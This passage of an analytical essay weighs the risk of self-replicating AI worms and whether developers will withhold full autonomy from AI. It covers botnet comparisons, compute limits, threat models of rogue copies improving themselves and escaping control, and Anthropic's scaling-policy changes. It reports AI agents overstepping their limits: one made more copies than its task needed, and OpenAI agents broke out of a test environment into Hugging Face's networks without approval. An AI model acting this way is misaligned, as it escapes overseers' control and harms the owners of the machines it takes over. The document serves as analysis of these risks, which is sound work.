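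These are real obstacles, but the file size is a weaker one than it sounds. Moving 119 gigabytes takes about two hours and forty minutes at 100 megabits per second, and could take a quarter of an hour between two well-connected servers. Companies move backups of that size every night, so noticing the transfer depends on someone watching that particular machine. Hardware is the more serious limit, because few computers can run a 119-gigabyte model and most that can belong to organisations with security staff.

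Smaller models fit on more machines but are less capable. Anthropic's researchers let a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model consult a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it got stuck. 华尔街见闻 reports that this didn't help at all, because the small model couldn't produce useful questions. Arntz (2026), in *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, an article for the security company Malwarebytes, notes that no model in Anthropic's tests was both small enough for household devices and capable enough to spread by itself.

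These limits make the fast, unstoppable spread seen in the simulator very unlikely for now, but they don't rule out growth. Better small models would ease the hardware limit, and a worm needs only enough careless owners to keep spreading.

### How much thinking can two million TV boxes do?

Zhou and Freeman chose off-brand Android TV boxes because criminals already control huge numbers of them through botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices that follow a criminal's commands. According to 华尔街见闻, a botnet called Kimwolf controlled more than two million devices at its peak, mostly such boxes and cheap routers. The researchers worked out what an AI worm could do with a network of that size.

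One copy of the 26-billion-parameter Gemma model needs 15 boxes, so two million boxes could run about 133,000 copies. By the same estimate, all those copies together would produce only 80,000 tokens per second, about as much as five ordinary AI servers containing a total of 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips.

The published numbers don't quite match. In the experiment, one group of 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens per second, so 133,000 groups would produce about 52,000 tokens per second, not 80,000. The higher total requires 0.6 tokens per second from each group, so the researchers may have assumed some improvement in speed. At 52,000 tokens per second, the botnet would match the output of about 26 H100s. With either figure, two million cheap devices would do the work of a few servers.

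Even 52,000 may be too high. The 15 test boxes were all on one local network. Hardly anyone owns 15 TV boxes, so a real group would be spread over many homes and would have to pass every intermediate result across the internet, which is slower. The group would also be fragile, because each box in the experiment held two of the model's layers and the model can't run with layers missing. If every box is switched on and reachable 95% of the time, all 15 are available together only 46% of the time. Spare boxes holding the same layers would fix this, but the same number of boxes would then run fewer copies.

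The speed of a single copy matters more than the total, because it determines how quickly the copy can act. At 0.39 tokens per second, an agent produces about 34,000 tokens a day. If breaking into a new device and setting it up takes 100,000 tokens of reasoning, the job takes about three days, and a full successor needs 15 devices rather than one. Reuters' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) also reports that parts of the process could take days on weak hardware. The three-day doubling time in the table above may therefore be too short for a worm running only on TV boxes. A mixed network would be faster, since a few captured machines with good chips could do the reasoning for all the others, as they did in the Toronto experiment.

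Anthropic's researchers also looked at how a network company might notice such a worm. Even a compressed model is several gigabytes, and it is unusual for a TV box to keep uploading that much. Boxes download gigabytes whenever somebody watches a film, but there is little reason for them to upload so much.

### How earlier worms and botnets ended

Ordinary malware gives some idea of how fast harmful software can spread and how well people manage to stop it. The WannaCry and NotPetya figures below come from *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the Centre for the Governance of AI. The Mirai figures come from *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (字母榜, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, and the Kimwolf figures come from *Massive Android botnet Kimwolf infects millions, strikes with DDoS* (Security Affairs).

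| Program | Spread | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Mirai, 2016 | 65,000 devices on its first day; over 600,000 at its peak | It relied on factory-set passwords |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Over 230,000 computers within 8 hours | A kill switch in its own code |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Roughly 670,000 computers | Its makers aimed it at Ukraine |
| Kimwolf, 2025 | About 1.83 million internet addresses at its daily peak | Takedowns of its command servers |
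| Toronto AI worm, 2026 | About 20 of 33 laboratory machines in 7 days | The size of the test network |

WannaCry infections doubled in less than half an hour, assuming the worm started from one machine. An AI worm with a doubling time of days would spread more than a hundred times slower, mostly because it has to copy gigabytes of data and reason about each target, while WannaCry was a small program that ran the same attack everywhere.

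A worm that spreads over weeks gives defenders time to study it and update their machines, but it may also go unnoticed for longer. WannaCry, by contrast, was so fast and destructive that security researchers around the world were working on it within hours.

The Kimwolf botnet is the most useful comparison, because it infected the same kind of device that Anthropic's researchers worry about and because defenders fought it for months. It was conspicuous, and QiAnXin XLab's *Kimwolf Exposed* reports that one command server's address briefly overtook Google at the top of a ranking of the world's most requested domains. After researchers and others took down several of these servers, the number of devices active each day fell from 1.83 million to about 200,000, according to Security Affairs. The remaining botnet was still large, and its operators moved their server addresses to a blockchain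 to make the next takedown harder.

The takedowns worked because hijacked boxes depend on instructions from a command server. An AI worm's main advantage would be that it could work without one. If each group of devices carried a model that made its own decisions, there would be no server to seize, and people would have to clean or disconnect the devices. The owner of a TV box that still plays films has little reason to do so and may never learn that anything is wrong. For this kind of worm, d could be very low for years.

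Defenders can also reduce b. The UK has banned weak default passwords on new smart devices. Internet providers can block the connections that a worm uses to get in. Such measures do nothing about devices already infected, but the reproduction number still falls if each copy finds fewer targets.

### Stolen machines and ordinary crime

At a minimum, a surviving population of copies would use other people's electricity and computing power. This harm is small, and in the case of TV boxes it is tiny. Two million hijacked boxes are worth far more to a criminal for their internet connections than for their processors.

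Botnets already exploit those connections without any AI. According to an estimate in Security Affairs, Kimwolf could direct nearly 30 terabits of junk traffic per second at a target, enough to knock most websites offline. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice, with German and Canadian police, acted against four botnets that had together infected more than three million cameras, video recorders and routers. 字母榜 reports that the operators had rented out the devices to other criminals and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, some with demands for money. Another network, BADBOX 2.0, let criminals route their traffic through other people's home internet connections, according to Arntz.

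An AI worm would add persistence to this and could get into devices that a fixed program can't. That would make a familiar problem worse and harder to clear up, but it would not by itself be a catastrophe. A population of copies could remain at this level of harm indefinitely.

### Damage on the scale of NotPetya

WannaCry and NotPetya destroyed data and may be the most expensive cyberattacks so far. Press reports usually put the damage from NotPetya at over $10 billion, but Halstead and Righetti reviewed the evidence and found it weak. The only academic study with a published method estimates $9.1 billion, combining $1.8 billion in direct losses at eight companies with a $7.3 billion fall in their customers' revenue. It leaves out Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections were. A rougher method that starts from a Ukrainian minister's statement gives only $2.6 billion. Halstead and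 Righetti estimate about $10 billion for NotPetya and $1–4 billion for WannaCry.

Both attacks could have been much worse. Seven hours after WannaCry appeared, a researcher registered a web address that the worm checked before encrypting files, which largely stopped the damage. NotPetya spread within company networks but, unlike WannaCry, had no means of spreading between them. Software updates that fixed the main security flaw had been available for one or two months before each attack. Halstead and Righetti think worst-case versions could have caused damage on the order of $100 billion, although better security has probably lowered the figure since.

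The year 2017 was unusual because hackers had leaked powerful attack tools developed by the US National Security Agency, including one that reportedly took its analysts nearly a year to build. Such tools, which Halstead and Righetti call "elite exploits", work against widely used software, require no mistake by the user, and give the attacker deep control. Very few people can make them, which is the main reason attacks like NotPetya are rare.

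AI could remove this bottleneck. In a survey, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters to imagine that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Under that scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage within the year roughly tripled. Under the study's separate risk model, the added damage from the first such worm is $1–10 billion a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered in each round, so these are rough orders of magnitude. The survey took place before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, which is much better at writing exploits than earlier models. The median expert thought AI would reach the imagined level in 2031, a date Halstead and Righetti now consider conservative.

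In this scenario, a person uses AI to write a worm. The worm is a small conventional program with no model inside, so no AI system has to copy itself. This design is better for causing sudden, widespread damage because carrying a language model would only slow the worm down.

An AI worm could also cause damage of this size without an exploit that works everywhere, because it can look for whatever weakness each machine has, such as a reused password or a forgotten update. Guan and colleagues warn that it could also act on newly published security notices within days, sooner than most organisations install updates. If it spread quietly through thousands of company networks and then destroyed their data on the same day, the cost could well rival NotPetya's. But it would spread slowly and have to remain unnoticed for weeks, and no experiment has tested whether it could do that against active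 defenders.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. 字母榜 reports that he put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, several times the worst case in Halstead and Righetti's study. Reuters reports that the warning surprised some security specialists, and that Anthropic's post on TV boxes a month later seemed to be the first attempt to explain how such a takeover might happen.

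The post supports only part of the warning. It makes a persistent botnet of cheap devices look plausible, but a network with the computing power of five servers is not going to take over the internet. Amodei's version therefore depends on the worm spreading to data centres and capturing much better chips. Anthropic's researchers raise this possibility, but their experiments did not demonstrate it. The owners of the most valuable chips also have the most to lose and the best means of noticing an intrusion.

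### Copies that keep improving

The most serious fear is of a population of copies that people can't recall and that gets better over time. Roughly, the argument is that if nobody can remove the copies, they have unlimited time, and some of them find ways to improve themselves or build better successors. Improved copies spread faster, which raises b, and hide better, which lowers d, so the population becomes harder to control the longer it exists. If it is pursuing something that conflicts with human interests, nobody can correct it any longer, and it may eventually be strong enough to win an open conflict.

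Each step is possible, but the conclusion depends on much more than self-replication. Above all, the copies must be able to do AI research. Anthropic thinks AI systems may soon have that ability. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, as writing that such systems could "autonomously design, build and train more capable successors" in the near future. But Clark was describing systems inside a leading laboratory, using its computers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* points out that speeding up AI development in this way takes more computing power.

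A rogue population would have very little computing power. In 2024 Meta used about 31 million H100-hours to train the largest model in its Llama 3.1 family. A botnet worth 40 H100s would need almost 90 years to do the same, even before accounting for the effect of scattering chips over home internet connections, which hampers training far more than ordinary use. *Rogue Replication Timeline* also assumes that rogue copies have little computing power, even though its author set out to imagine a chaotic future. In the scenario's first year, the copies can only adjust their models slightly and write better harnesses.

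A rogue population doesn't have to pay to train its own successors if other people keep publishing better models, which weakens this objection. Whenever a company releases a stronger open-weight model, existing copies could download it and switch to it. In the fictional scenario, most of the rogue population switches this way within about a month of a powerful model leaking. These upgrades would never put the copies ahead of the best AI that people have, but they would keep the copies from becoming obsolete.

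The argument also assumes that the copies steer towards the same ends over many generations and changes of model, and that these ends are bad for people. A population could just as well drift from its original purpose. Copies with different instructions might compete for the same machines, and a copy that swaps its weights for a newer model may end up with one that refuses to continue. Evolution is a partial answer to this objection, because copies that happen to favour spreading will leave more successors than those that don't. A tendency to spread could therefore take hold even if nobody intended it. But this process selects for survival, and a program can survive very well by being inconspicuous and harmless.

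Finally, defenders would have to fall behind and stay behind. They start with better models, far more chips, and the legal power to switch machines off. They could lose that lead if the strongest AI systems escaped or if people stopped paying attention. Either would be a much bigger change than the appearance of a self-copying program.

The worst case can't be ruled out, but it involves capable AI research systems with access to large data centres. The experiments with small models and TV boxes offer almost no support for it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) reflects a similar view of the source of the danger. By late 2025, METR was combining its research on autonomous capabilities with research on how far AI can automate AI development.

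### Are criminals the nearer danger?

Many security specialists think other threats should take priority over self-replicating AI. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told the news agency AFP that Anthropic's results fitted with related research, but that he considered people using AI to improve their attacks a bigger threat at present than AI systems going rogue. Watkins told Live Science, in comments on the Palisade study, that self-replication was probably less urgent than ransomware and stolen passwords.

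Recent cases support them. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes operations in which suspected state groups and ordinary criminals used Claude for hacking. In one, two people whom Anthropic described as undergraduates in Hunan, China, used swarms of agents to attack about fifty organisations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. They obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. No comparable attack by an AI population running independently on other people's machines is on record.

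Criminals also have a reason not to release an AI that replicates outside their control. Someone who builds a botnet for profit needs to be able to give it orders and collect the money. An uncontrollable worm is more likely to come from people who want destruction for its own sake, or from people who make a mistake. Such mistakes are not rare. Robert Morris did not intend his 1988 worm to severely slow the early internet, and NotPetya's makers were targeting Ukraine when their worm also did heavy damage to companies in other countries.

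## Why might developers never grant AI systems full independence?

Legitimate AI companies, like criminals who run botnets for profit, want software that keeps taking orders, and they also have customers and valuable property to lose. The restraint argument starts from those interests. Its defenders rarely set it out step by step, but the strongest version goes roughly like this:

1. To spread and do serious harm, a self-copying AI system needs access (to weights, networks and powerful machines) and authority (to spend money, run code and act without approval).
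2. Developers and their customers control both.
3. They have decisive reasons never to hand over so much that they could no longer stop the system.
4. They will notice when they are about to do so, and will act on those reasons.

If all four premises are true, nobody will build a dangerous replicator.

The argument is compatible with AI becoming much more capable. The results of the replication experiments are consistent with all four premises, since the researchers gave those agents their tools, targets and instructions. A company can also delegate a lot to an agent, even leaving it alone for a week, and still satisfy premise 3 as long as someone can switch it off. Most of the published debate concerns premise 3, and the people who accept it give quite different reasons.

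### Property, computing bills and lawsuits

A leading model's weights are among the most valuable things its developer owns. At $2 per chip-hour, training Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model would have cost about $62 million, not counting salaries, data and failed attempts. A developer that let such a model copy itself to outside machines would be giving the weights to anyone who found a copy. Running models is also expensive. At the same price, a thousand chips cost $17.5 million a year, and a company can't sell time on chips that an agent is using for its own purposes.

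Meta, however, gave those weights away. The motive to protect a model as property applies only to companies that make their money by charging for access to a model whose weights they keep secret.

Accidents also cost money. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four companies that worked on self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and how it will fare is still unclear. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety helped cause the commercial failures.

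Four companies make a small sample, and cars are a favourable case because it is easy to tell who made the car that hit someone. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still argue about which harms the products cause and market pressure arguably failed to make companies careful. A runaway copy of a closed model would be more like the car, since only one company should have the weights, but a modified open-weight model could have come from almost anyone, so its developer would have much less to fear from a lawsuit.

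A reputation for caution can also be worth money. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told Bloomberg in a December 2025 interview, reprinted by Movistar Plus+ (2025), that 90% of S&P 500 companies use Microsoft's everyday software and that Microsoft had earned their trust by being careful. Semafor's *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* adds that these customers aren't asking for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They would be happy with "average intelligence with superhuman reliability", so they have no reason to pay for an agent nobody can stop.

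### Authority that systems have to earn

Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that an AI system has to prove reliable on less important decisions before an organisation lets it make important ones. Their example is a robot sent to buy paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, so it would never be given an important decision. They expect this screening to come mostly from market forces, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

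Developers who would withhold full independence prefer methods from other kinds of engineering, such as monitoring, automatic cut-offs and reversible actions, to having a person approve every action. Requiring approval each time would lose most of the benefit of automation, so the reviewer would end up approving everything unread, or the business would lose out to a less careful rival. For self-replication, the most useful method is probably "least privilege", a computer security rule that gives each program only the access its task requires. An agent that answers customers' emails doesn't need a cloud account, and without one it can't rent a server for a copy of itself.

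AI systems' reliability has lagged behind the scores that companies advertise. In a paper described by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026), Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues urge developers to measure reliability separately from accuracy for this reason. An agent that makes a thousand payments a day with 99% accuracy still gets ten wrong each day.

But if AI systems are denied authority because they are unreliable, they will gradually get more of it as they improve. Nothing in the argument implies that this expansion would stop short of full autonomy. Agents have already improved a good deal. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan criticised Google in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, for disclosing too little about a team of agents that had supposedly built an operating system from one prompt. They still counted the project as part of the mounting evidence that agents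 can work on some tasks for very long periods with little or no help.

Earning trust in stages also works only if good behaviour on small tasks predicts good behaviour on large ones. A system that behaved well until it had enough power would pass every early test. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem and expect AI to get better at detecting it as well.

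The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect much faster progress. Their reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, and that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a tool for predicting sepsis, but 76% of doctors in a survey the reply cites had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without asking their institution. It also cites Grok, X's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update. The company took Grok down briefly, and people soon went back to asking it factual questions.

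Doctors' use of chatbots is weak evidence against restraint, because the doctors still decide on the treatment. Grok is better evidence, because a conspicuous failure didn't drive its users away. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the market punishes poor control. The AI Futures Project adds that AI companies face little regulation and can use a new model internally as soon as they have trained it. Evidence from hospitals is therefore a poor guide to what those companies will do.

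Narayanan and Kapoor also don't quite claim that nobody will build a dangerous replicator. They leave military AI out of their analysis, and they name circumstances in which their optimism about accidents could prove wrong. Competition might be unusually intense, or a company might be so large that its mistakes do enormous damage before it goes out of business. They also mention that an obscure company's agent might escape and copy itself. For this last danger, they recommend better cybersecurity and sturdier infrastructure to protect the systems such an agent would attack, which is sensible advice but concerns what to do after restraint has failed.

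### Would an AI system want to survive?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that this instinct leads to the impulse to dominate others. On this view, because AI did not evolve, it would have a drive to survive or spread only if somebody built one into it, and engineers have no reason to do so.

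The argument that AI systems have no survival instinct because they don't evolve is persuasive. The usual objection is that a system may still pursue survival as a means to some other goal. Also, a population of copies outside human control would evolve.

LeCun's reassurance also covers a kind of AI that hardly anyone uses yet. *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026) reproduces his reply to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in which he agreed that language models are "intrinsically unsafe" because they have no objectives and merely imitate the people who wrote their training text. He wants to replace them with what he calls objective-driven AI, which would plan its actions to fulfil a goal that people give it and would be built so that it could not break its safety rules. Slides from a Harvard talk by LeCun (2024) describe the aim as "by design, not by fine-tuning",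 referring to the extra training that is now companies' main method for making language models behave. In 2025 he compared the task to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation, according to the Digital Watch Observatory's *Steering the future of AI*.

All the agents in the replication experiments were language models, so his argument provides little reassurance about them, especially the one that always made more copies than its task needed.

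Even the proposed replacement may have drives. LeCun's design for it includes an "intrinsic cost", a built-in measure of discomfort that the machine tries to keep low and that would produce something like emotions. The essay *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argues that several parts of this cost would work directly against human control. LeCun could presumably choose different parts, but his argument that nobody would build in such drives is less reassuring when his own best-known design arguably contains some.

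### What the last step is worth

Another reason for restraint, given by Suleyman (2025) in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, is that people can get most of what they want from AI without giving up control. He proposes very capable systems that each specialise in one field, with "real restrictions on autonomy". He thinks these would bring "almost all the benefits of AI" while avoiding the most extreme risks.

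His main evidence is a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis. It solved 85% of the difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes as a challenge to its readers, while doctors solved about 20%. But diagnosis is an easy example for his argument, because the system reads about a patient and returns an answer, which doesn't require a bank account or unrestricted access to other people's computers. A programming agent would be a harder test, because much of its value comes from working for hours without anyone watching.

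His claim holds up well even there, if "full autonomy" means that nobody can stop the system. An agent that works alone for a week produces the same code whether or not it has an off-switch, so customers would have no reason to pay for removing the switch. This is probably the best argument for restraint, and it would still apply if AI became reliable.

To keep an off switch usable, however, somebody has to read the logs and understand them well enough to know when to intervene, and the company needs a way to carry on working while the agent is off. A company that would never remove the switch might well cut spending on both. Suleyman also concedes that less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely, which he calls a collective action problem.

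### What executives have promised

Suleyman has gone further than most executives in saying what he wouldn't build. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing any system with "the potential to run away from us", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. In an interview with The National (2025), he called for limits on AI that improves itself and operates with "complete autonomy", and said that some people were already designing systems to set their own goals.

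In September 2026 Suleyman warned that an AI system able to set its own goals, earn its own money and own assets would amount to a new species, according to The News International's *Microsoft warns AI could become a rival ‘silicon species’* (2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the same month that advanced AI must remain under human control, as Compton (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes Suleyman's simplest statement of his position, from 30 November: "if we can’t align it we should not build it". To align a system is to make it reliably pursue what people intend.

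These statements are clear, but they commit Microsoft to less than they seem to. A company can keep such a promise and still release a dangerous system if it wrongly believes the system is aligned. The promise also depends on people who may leave or change their minds, unless the company turns it into a policy that others can check.

Other developers have taken different positions. The same article reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how far AI should surpass human intelligence, which would restrict its capability rather than its autonomy. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that good choices could make the risks very small but never zero. According to the Marketing AI Institute, Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, thinks that AI will be in charge in the long term and that people just need to make sure it is friendly.

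A remark by Joshua Achiam of OpenAI weakens the restraint argument more than Musk's does, because Achiam doesn't expect restraint to prevent rogue AI. *Rogue AI Agents wreak havoc as concern grows at OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as expecting many rogue AI systems that need little human support within a few years. He calls a strategy of pure containment or alignment "a kind of wishful thinking". But he doubts that the result will be nearly as catastrophic as people predict, since he isn't sure what power such systems would have to coerce anyone.

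### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should withhold full autonomy, which is different from predicting that they will. All four authors work at Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. The paper divides AI agents into five levels by how much of the program the model controls.

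| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | Which branch of the program to follow | How each branch works |
| Tool call | Which tool to use and with what inputs | What the program does overall |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, when, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
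| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, unless someone adds limits |

Feng and colleagues' scale, by contrast, is based on what the user does, so the two scales can rate the same agent differently. An agent that writes and runs code while its user watches every line is at the top of the first scale but near the bottom of Feng and colleagues'.

Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing and industry surveys, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as privacy, safety and truthfulness. Some risks exist at every level of autonomy because the underlying models produce false information. Others grow as people give up control, and security is the clearest example. At the first four levels, developers choose what code an agent can use, so they can, for example, block it from contacting outsiders. Once an agent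 can write and run new code, it can open security holes that the developers never considered. Safety risks also grow, because steps that look harmless individually can combine to cause harm.

Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the danger of full autonomy with a false alarm from 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared the warning systems and found the mistake. They conclude that fully autonomous agents have "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms. A later paper, *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025), also opposes full autonomy.

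Mitchell and colleagues better support the claim that risk rises with autonomy than any estimate of how large the risk is, because they list possible harms without measuring how often they happen at each level. A bigger problem is that they define full autonomy inconsistently. Their table of levels counts an agent as fully autonomous if it creates and executes new code, which ordinary programming assistants do all day, so by that definition developers broke the proposed rule long ago. Elsewhere they add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", which would limit the ban to something close to full autonomy in the sense of this dispute.

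In early 2025, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies were holding back agents that make purchases on their own, because an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Companies have since begun selling such agents.

Mitchell and colleagues discuss some of the replies from people who value autonomous agents. Fully autonomous machines might help scientists understand human intelligence, or make up for human error and irrationality. Some also think that artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people in every area, would have to be fully autonomous, so giving up full autonomy would mean losing its help with problems like hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people could build such AI and still keep some control over it.

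People with an off-switch can panic, or use a powerful system to hurt others, and a system that always obeys whoever holds the controls will also obey someone who steals them. In 1980 people corrected the machines, but sometimes the machines will be right and the people wrong. This is a decent argument for letting AI systems refuse some orders, and for not letting one person hold all the controls. It is a much weaker argument for a system that nobody can stop, because then nobody could correct the machine's errors either. Narayanan and Kapoor note that where people are too slow, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already give the fast part of the job to a narrow automatic tool and keep people in charge of the whole.

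### Has restraint lasted before?

Scientists have sometimes left a tempting technology alone, and human reproductive cloning is the best-known case. After researchers announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, many people expected a cloned human baby to follow, but nobody has produced credible evidence of one. Scientists doing that kind of research almost universally denounced the idea, according to Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* (2015), and many countries made it illegal.

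Several things besides disapproval helped prevent human cloning. Dolly was the only lamb to result from 277 reconstructed eggs, so anyone trying to clone a person would expect miscarriages and sick children. Demand was low, since infertile couples had other options. An attempt needs a skilled clinic, donated eggs and a woman willing to carry the pregnancy. The line is also unusually clear, because a doctor can't gradually end up cloning a baby without noticing. And scientists could keep the useful part of the technique, since many countries still allowed them to clone cells for research.

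In 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists to voluntarily pause certain genetic engineering experiments with recombinant DNA until someone had assessed the dangers, as Quartz recounts. Scientists largely complied, but they wanted to use the technique, and most of the work resumed under safety rules after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California. The pause worked as a temporary measure, but it offers little support for the idea that people will refrain from something useful forever.

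One person can also break a consensus. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, although most of his field considered this unacceptable. A Chinese court sent him to prison and the practice hasn't spread, which is a fairly good outcome for genetics. With self-copying software, one violation could be enough to defeat the consensus, because the copies might keep replicating after their maker's arrest.

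Nuclear technology gives mixed evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly harms the country that built it. They expect careless AI use to mostly harm the country responsible too. This argument holds for an unreliable hospital system, but a self-copying agent doesn't stay in the country that released it, so here the comparison favours the other side. They also note that efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons were partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, they argue, and rivals can match the leading models within months.

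People have also hesitated over geoengineering and over medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers, despite strong incentives to go ahead (Korzekwa, 2023, *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*). Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) finds a surprising number of strategically promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, even though many at the time thought them inevitable. Both projects searched specifically for examples of restraint, so they can show that it happens but not how often.

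Few people want an AI system that nobody can stop, just as few want a cloned baby, but the other conditions for restraint are mostly missing. Copying software is cheap and easy to hide, and no obvious line separates a very independent agent from one that is out of control. The precedents therefore make it believable that major companies would refuse to build such a system deliberately, but they give much less reason to expect everyone else to refuse.

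### Where the argument could fail

Competition could undermine premise 3. A reason to withhold full independence that would settle the matter for a company alone in its market may not do so when a rival is winning customers with agents it supervises less.

Gradual delegation threatens premise 4 because a company can make its promise sincerely and still fail to notice that it has become too dependent on its systems to switch them off. Release by other people threatens premise 2 because it transfers the decision from the developer to someone who may share none of the developer's reasons for caution.

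An AI system that takes its independence also undermines premise 2, but here the developer had control and lost it. It casts doubt on part of premise 1 as well, since a system that can break into a machine needs no authority to use it. This has already happened in a limited form. *On the Loose* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in the company's internal test environment, reached the internet and got into Hugging Face's networks without anyone's knowledge or approval. Their weights never left OpenAI's computers, so the company could still shut the agents down once it knew what they were doing.

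## What do company policies and laws say about self-replication and autonomy?

None of the main AI laws bans self-replication. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each once had a written rule requiring stronger safeguards for a model able to replicate itself, and all three have since removed or weakened it. The laws that followed mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. This matters for the restraint argument because testing every model against a written threshold is the most concrete way for a company to notice that it is about to lose control of one.

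### Anthropic drops a threshold

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of conditional promises. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company had to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3 meant better protection against misuse and theft of the model's weights. The first version of the policy listed early signs of self-replication among the triggers for ASL-3. A model would have met that condition by succeeding at half of a set of test tasks.

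Air and colleagues trace later changes to Anthropic's policy. In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic made replication a "checkpoint" that a model could reach without needing ASL-3. It also narrowed the policy's aim from containment, which included stopping a model from getting its own weights out, to security. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds.

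In explaining the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic says its thresholds proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because tests often failed to show whether a model was safe or dangerous. Its example is biology and it doesn't mention replication, but replication has the same problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well on most of RepliBench, but that didn't show whether it would keep running for even a day outside a laboratory. Anthropic also blames slow progress by governments, and says some of the strongest safeguards are beyond what any single company can do. It quotes a report by the research organisation RAND, which calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

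Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends to the whole industry. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protections when a model reaches its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. It makes weaker commitments at the thresholds closest to loss of control. At the threshold for high-stakes sabotage, it commits to describing its models' capabilities and how it monitors them, and at the threshold for automating AI research, it commits to pursuing the relevant goals on a published list.

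Removing the replication trigger probably changed little in practice. Anthropic has applied ASL-3 safeguards to its stronger models since May 2025, so a model good enough at replication to be worrying would almost certainly have them already. But those safeguards are mainly meant to stop people from misusing or stealing a model, and they may not stop a model that escapes on its own.

Critics were more upset about the policy's reliability than about any one threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, giving his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had already answered that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said so. He is right about the text, but this also means the policy was never strong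 evidence of what Anthropic would do once a threshold became inconvenient.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version, took effect on 8 July. In its notes on the three updates before it, Anthropic (2026) describes changes to the definitions for AI research and for chemical and biological weapons, and new powers for the trust that helps oversee the company, but doesn't mention replication.

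### OpenAI's research category

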